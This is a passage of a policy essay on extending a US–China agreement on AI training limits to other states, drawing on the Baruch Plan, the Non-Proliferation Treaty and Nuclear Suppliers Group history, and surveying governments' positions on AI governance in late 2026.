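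Daley uses this kind of agreement as his test case. Each country would declare large runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This is weaker than a cap, and a violation would do less damage because the other country could speed up its own work as soon as it found out. Daley accepts that the leading country would have no reason to join if it expected a permanent advantage from being first.

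Governments also have to respond to the violations they detect. Dodge and Hochberg observe that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, then withdrew after five years of complaints failed to bring Russia back into compliance. Daley would have the United States and China decide beforehand which breaches are serious and how to respond to them. A government that had paused or delayed a training run could also keep the chips, staff and power ready to restart it. Its rival would then know that a secret run was unlikely to gain more than a few weeks.

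## Extending a two-power agreement to other states

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, companies in France, the United Arab Emirates or India could still do so. These companies are behind today, but Washington and Beijing would not hold back for long while they caught up. The United States faced the same problem with the atomic bomb. Its 1946 proposal for a world authority failed, but it had far more success with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it drafted with the Soviet Union and then opened to other states.

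### The Baruch Plan

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, urged President Truman to begin with the great powers by approaching Moscow directly, with British support. He warned that the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group that included many small nations. Kissinger and Allison describe the arrangement he wanted as a great-power "condominium". Truman gave the problem to a committee led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and it recommended an international authority.

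The authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and any reactor that could make material for bombs. The committee's advisers thought inspectors could not reliably police such plants while governments ran them, because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb. If the authority alone were allowed to run them, any plant run by a government would be a violation. The United States would eventually give up its bombs and share what it knew.

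The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and said no country should be able to veto it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. Only the United States had any bombs, and it refused to destroy them in return for a promise.

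Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. If the system then collapsed, only the Americans would know how to build more. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington, so a pro-American majority could have run the Soviet atomic industry and, without the veto, voted to punish Moscow. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and probably no plan would have made him stop. A UN commission approved the American proposal in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

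### The Nonproliferation Treaty

By 1964 Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Ireland first raised the idea of a treaty to prevent this at the United Nations in 1958, but it could not go ahead until Washington and Moscow agreed. For years they argued over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed-nationality crews, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a share in the weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, the two governments submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967.

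Other countries then changed the text. The drafts had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico led a successful effort to add a binding article requiring negotiations on it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. McNamara counts about 25 years from the arrival of nuclear weapons to a working treaty.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from countries that already had it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised not to help anyone else get one, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. American or Soviet alliances already protected many countries, which gave them another reason to sign.

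The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and guard against its misuse, took on the inspections required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors compare each country's records of nuclear material with what they find on site, and aim to notice if enough for one bomb goes missing. They cannot punish violations, but they report them to the agency's board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Many governments have since allowed inspectors to look beyond declared sites.

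The states without weapons complain that the treaty made a temporary difference permanent. They must accept inspections, while the five keep their arsenals with no deadline for disarmament. India refused to sign, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and later called the system "nuclear apartheid". China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, the same year as France. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. But the original bargain has held better than most people expected in 1963. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have promised not to build a bomb, and only nine states have one.

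### What Washington and Beijing could offer

Other governments will not give up advanced AI just because the United States and China want them to. The nuclear bargain suggests what they might want in return.

| | Nuclear bargain | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Reactors, fuel and training | Compute and access to advanced models |
| Protection | Alliances | Warnings of AI incidents and help repairing software |
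| Restraint by the powers | A promise to negotiate disarmament | Limits that also bind American and Chinese companies |
| What the powers can withhold | Nuclear fuel and equipment | Chips, rented compute and model access |

Poorer countries have already asked for compute. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If the United States and China supplied a pool of 10,000 H100 chips, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to train a useful model, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. The two powers could therefore supply the pool without helping anyone break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but it would pass a limit of 10²⁵ in a month.

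The restraint that the two powers accept for themselves probably matters more than the chips. A single ceiling for every country would avoid the worst feature of the Nonproliferation Treaty, since American and Chinese companies would have to obey it too. Those companies would still have an advantage, because they would be at or near the ceiling when it took effect, but countries that were behind could catch up, which the treaty forbids. If Washington and Beijing set a higher ceiling for themselves, they would invite India's old complaint about the treaty, that it holds other states to stricter rules than the nuclear powers.

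Threats to withhold technology work best if the two powers make them together, because a country refused by one can otherwise turn to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way on nuclear exports after India's 1974 nuclear test, when they and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment.

On AI, Washington currently uses its power over other countries against China. Its November move against rented chips targeted suppliers in several of those countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Beijing can also withhold supplies. In July 2023, after the first American controls, it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, according to The Strategist. Neither country is likely to help enforce the other's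 restrictions until they agree on what the restrictions are for.

### Chip makers and other developers

The United States and China could not control chips without help from Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory makers and the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, largely because Washington asked it to. These countries would give up sales to enforce a two-power agreement, and would reasonably expect a say in its terms.

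Taiwan is the hardest case, because it is not a member of the United Nations and Beijing would not let it sign a treaty as a state. However, the International Atomic Energy Agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites since it stopped recognising Taiwan as a member in 1971, under an arrangement that includes the United States. Beijing has tolerated this for decades. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories without requiring anyone to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

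European developers might find a rule on training fairly easy to accept. EU law already requires them to notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the same duty applies to American and Chinese companies that sell such models in Europe. The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on foreign chips. The Emirates are building a very large data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi with American chips, so Washington could make the supply of those chips conditional on a limit on training.

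India would be harder to persuade, and it learned from its nuclear history that holding out can bring benefits. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy reactors and fuel after India agreed to inspections of its civilian plants, even though it kept its nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption had the benefit of bringing much of India's programme under inspection, but it also showed other governments that a sufficiently important country could refuse the treaty and later receive most of its benefits.

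Open-weight models weaken all of this leverage, since nobody can withhold a file that is already public. Washington and Beijing could agree to stop their companies from publishing models above a certain level of danger, much as the nuclear powers promised not to transfer nuclear weapons. This would cover most of the risk at first because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. But a single release by a developer elsewhere could undo the agreement, so other countries would have to join before their companies reached that level. A treaty takes years, and copies of leading models have usually appeared sooner than that.

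Many of those countries like open models because they can run them without American or Chinese permission. Access to a closed model over the internet is a poor substitute because a government can cut it off, as they saw in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Any offer of access would need a guarantee that neither Washington nor Beijing could cancel it during a trade dispute.

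### Where governments stood in late 2026

In 1946 the United States, then the leading nuclear power, proposed a world authority over atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The United States now leads in AI, but *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he called such efforts "globalist". He also acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026).

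China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, and in July 2026 he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The proposal appeals to developing countries because it emphasises sharing the technology, but American officials could easily see an organisation based in China as a way to spread Chinese standards. Xi gives up little by supporting rules in general terms as long as Washington blocks them.

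Other governments have begun seeking controls on AI without the United States or China. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release, and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and the Netherlands signed, but India did not. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) noted that the United States and China were also missing. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained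 the group's frustration by saying he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Signatories promise to use common methods for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents faster. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies, and reports that Bessent took part although neither the United States nor China signed. The text is weakest on open models, because developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and no Chinese company is listed as a signatory. Britain wants to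 take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His deadline is very optimistic, given what Trump had said four days earlier.

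### Starting with two or with many

A wider agreement could grow from the US–China dialogue or from the group of governments that has started without either country.

Guterres has made the main argument against leaving AI governance to the two powers. He said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026). The argument is partly about fairness, since an AI accident could harm people whose governments had no part in the rules. It is also practical, because Dutch or Korean officials will enforce the rules less carefully if they feel that Washington and Beijing have dictated to them.

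The Nonproliferation Treaty is a fairly good answer to the objection that two powers should not write rules for everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first draft, but Ireland had proposed the idea, Mexico improved the text, and nearly every country eventually joined. The objection also has little force against an agreement that restrains only the two states that sign it. Kenya, for example, loses nothing if American and Chinese companies have to test their models more carefully. The objection becomes serious when the two ask other states to accept limits, and by then they should already be keeping those limits themselves. The nuclear powers asked other states to accept inspections at once but set no date for their own disarmament, and non-nuclear states have criticized them for it ever since.

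The case against universal talks is that they would be too slow for a technology moving as fast as Kissinger and Allison described. All 193 UN members have a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*, and any of them can slow it down. GDN Online reported that the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty.

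Large groups of states can agree quickly after an alarming event if the agreement demands little of them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them. It entered into force the following month. The convention was easy to agree on because it did not restrict any country's reactors, and an agency already existed to pass on the notices.

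Rules on AI could extend to other states at different speeds. Arrangements for incident warnings could include many countries almost at once. Washington and Beijing have promised each other a channel, the Paris signatories want to share similar reports, and all of them could use the same form. A limit on training should start with the United States and China, whose companies are closest to reaching it. The chip-making countries would have to join next, because the limit could not last without them, followed by any country with data centres large enough to exceed it. Trump might find this easier to accept than a global negotiation, since he would be inviting others to join an American agreement.
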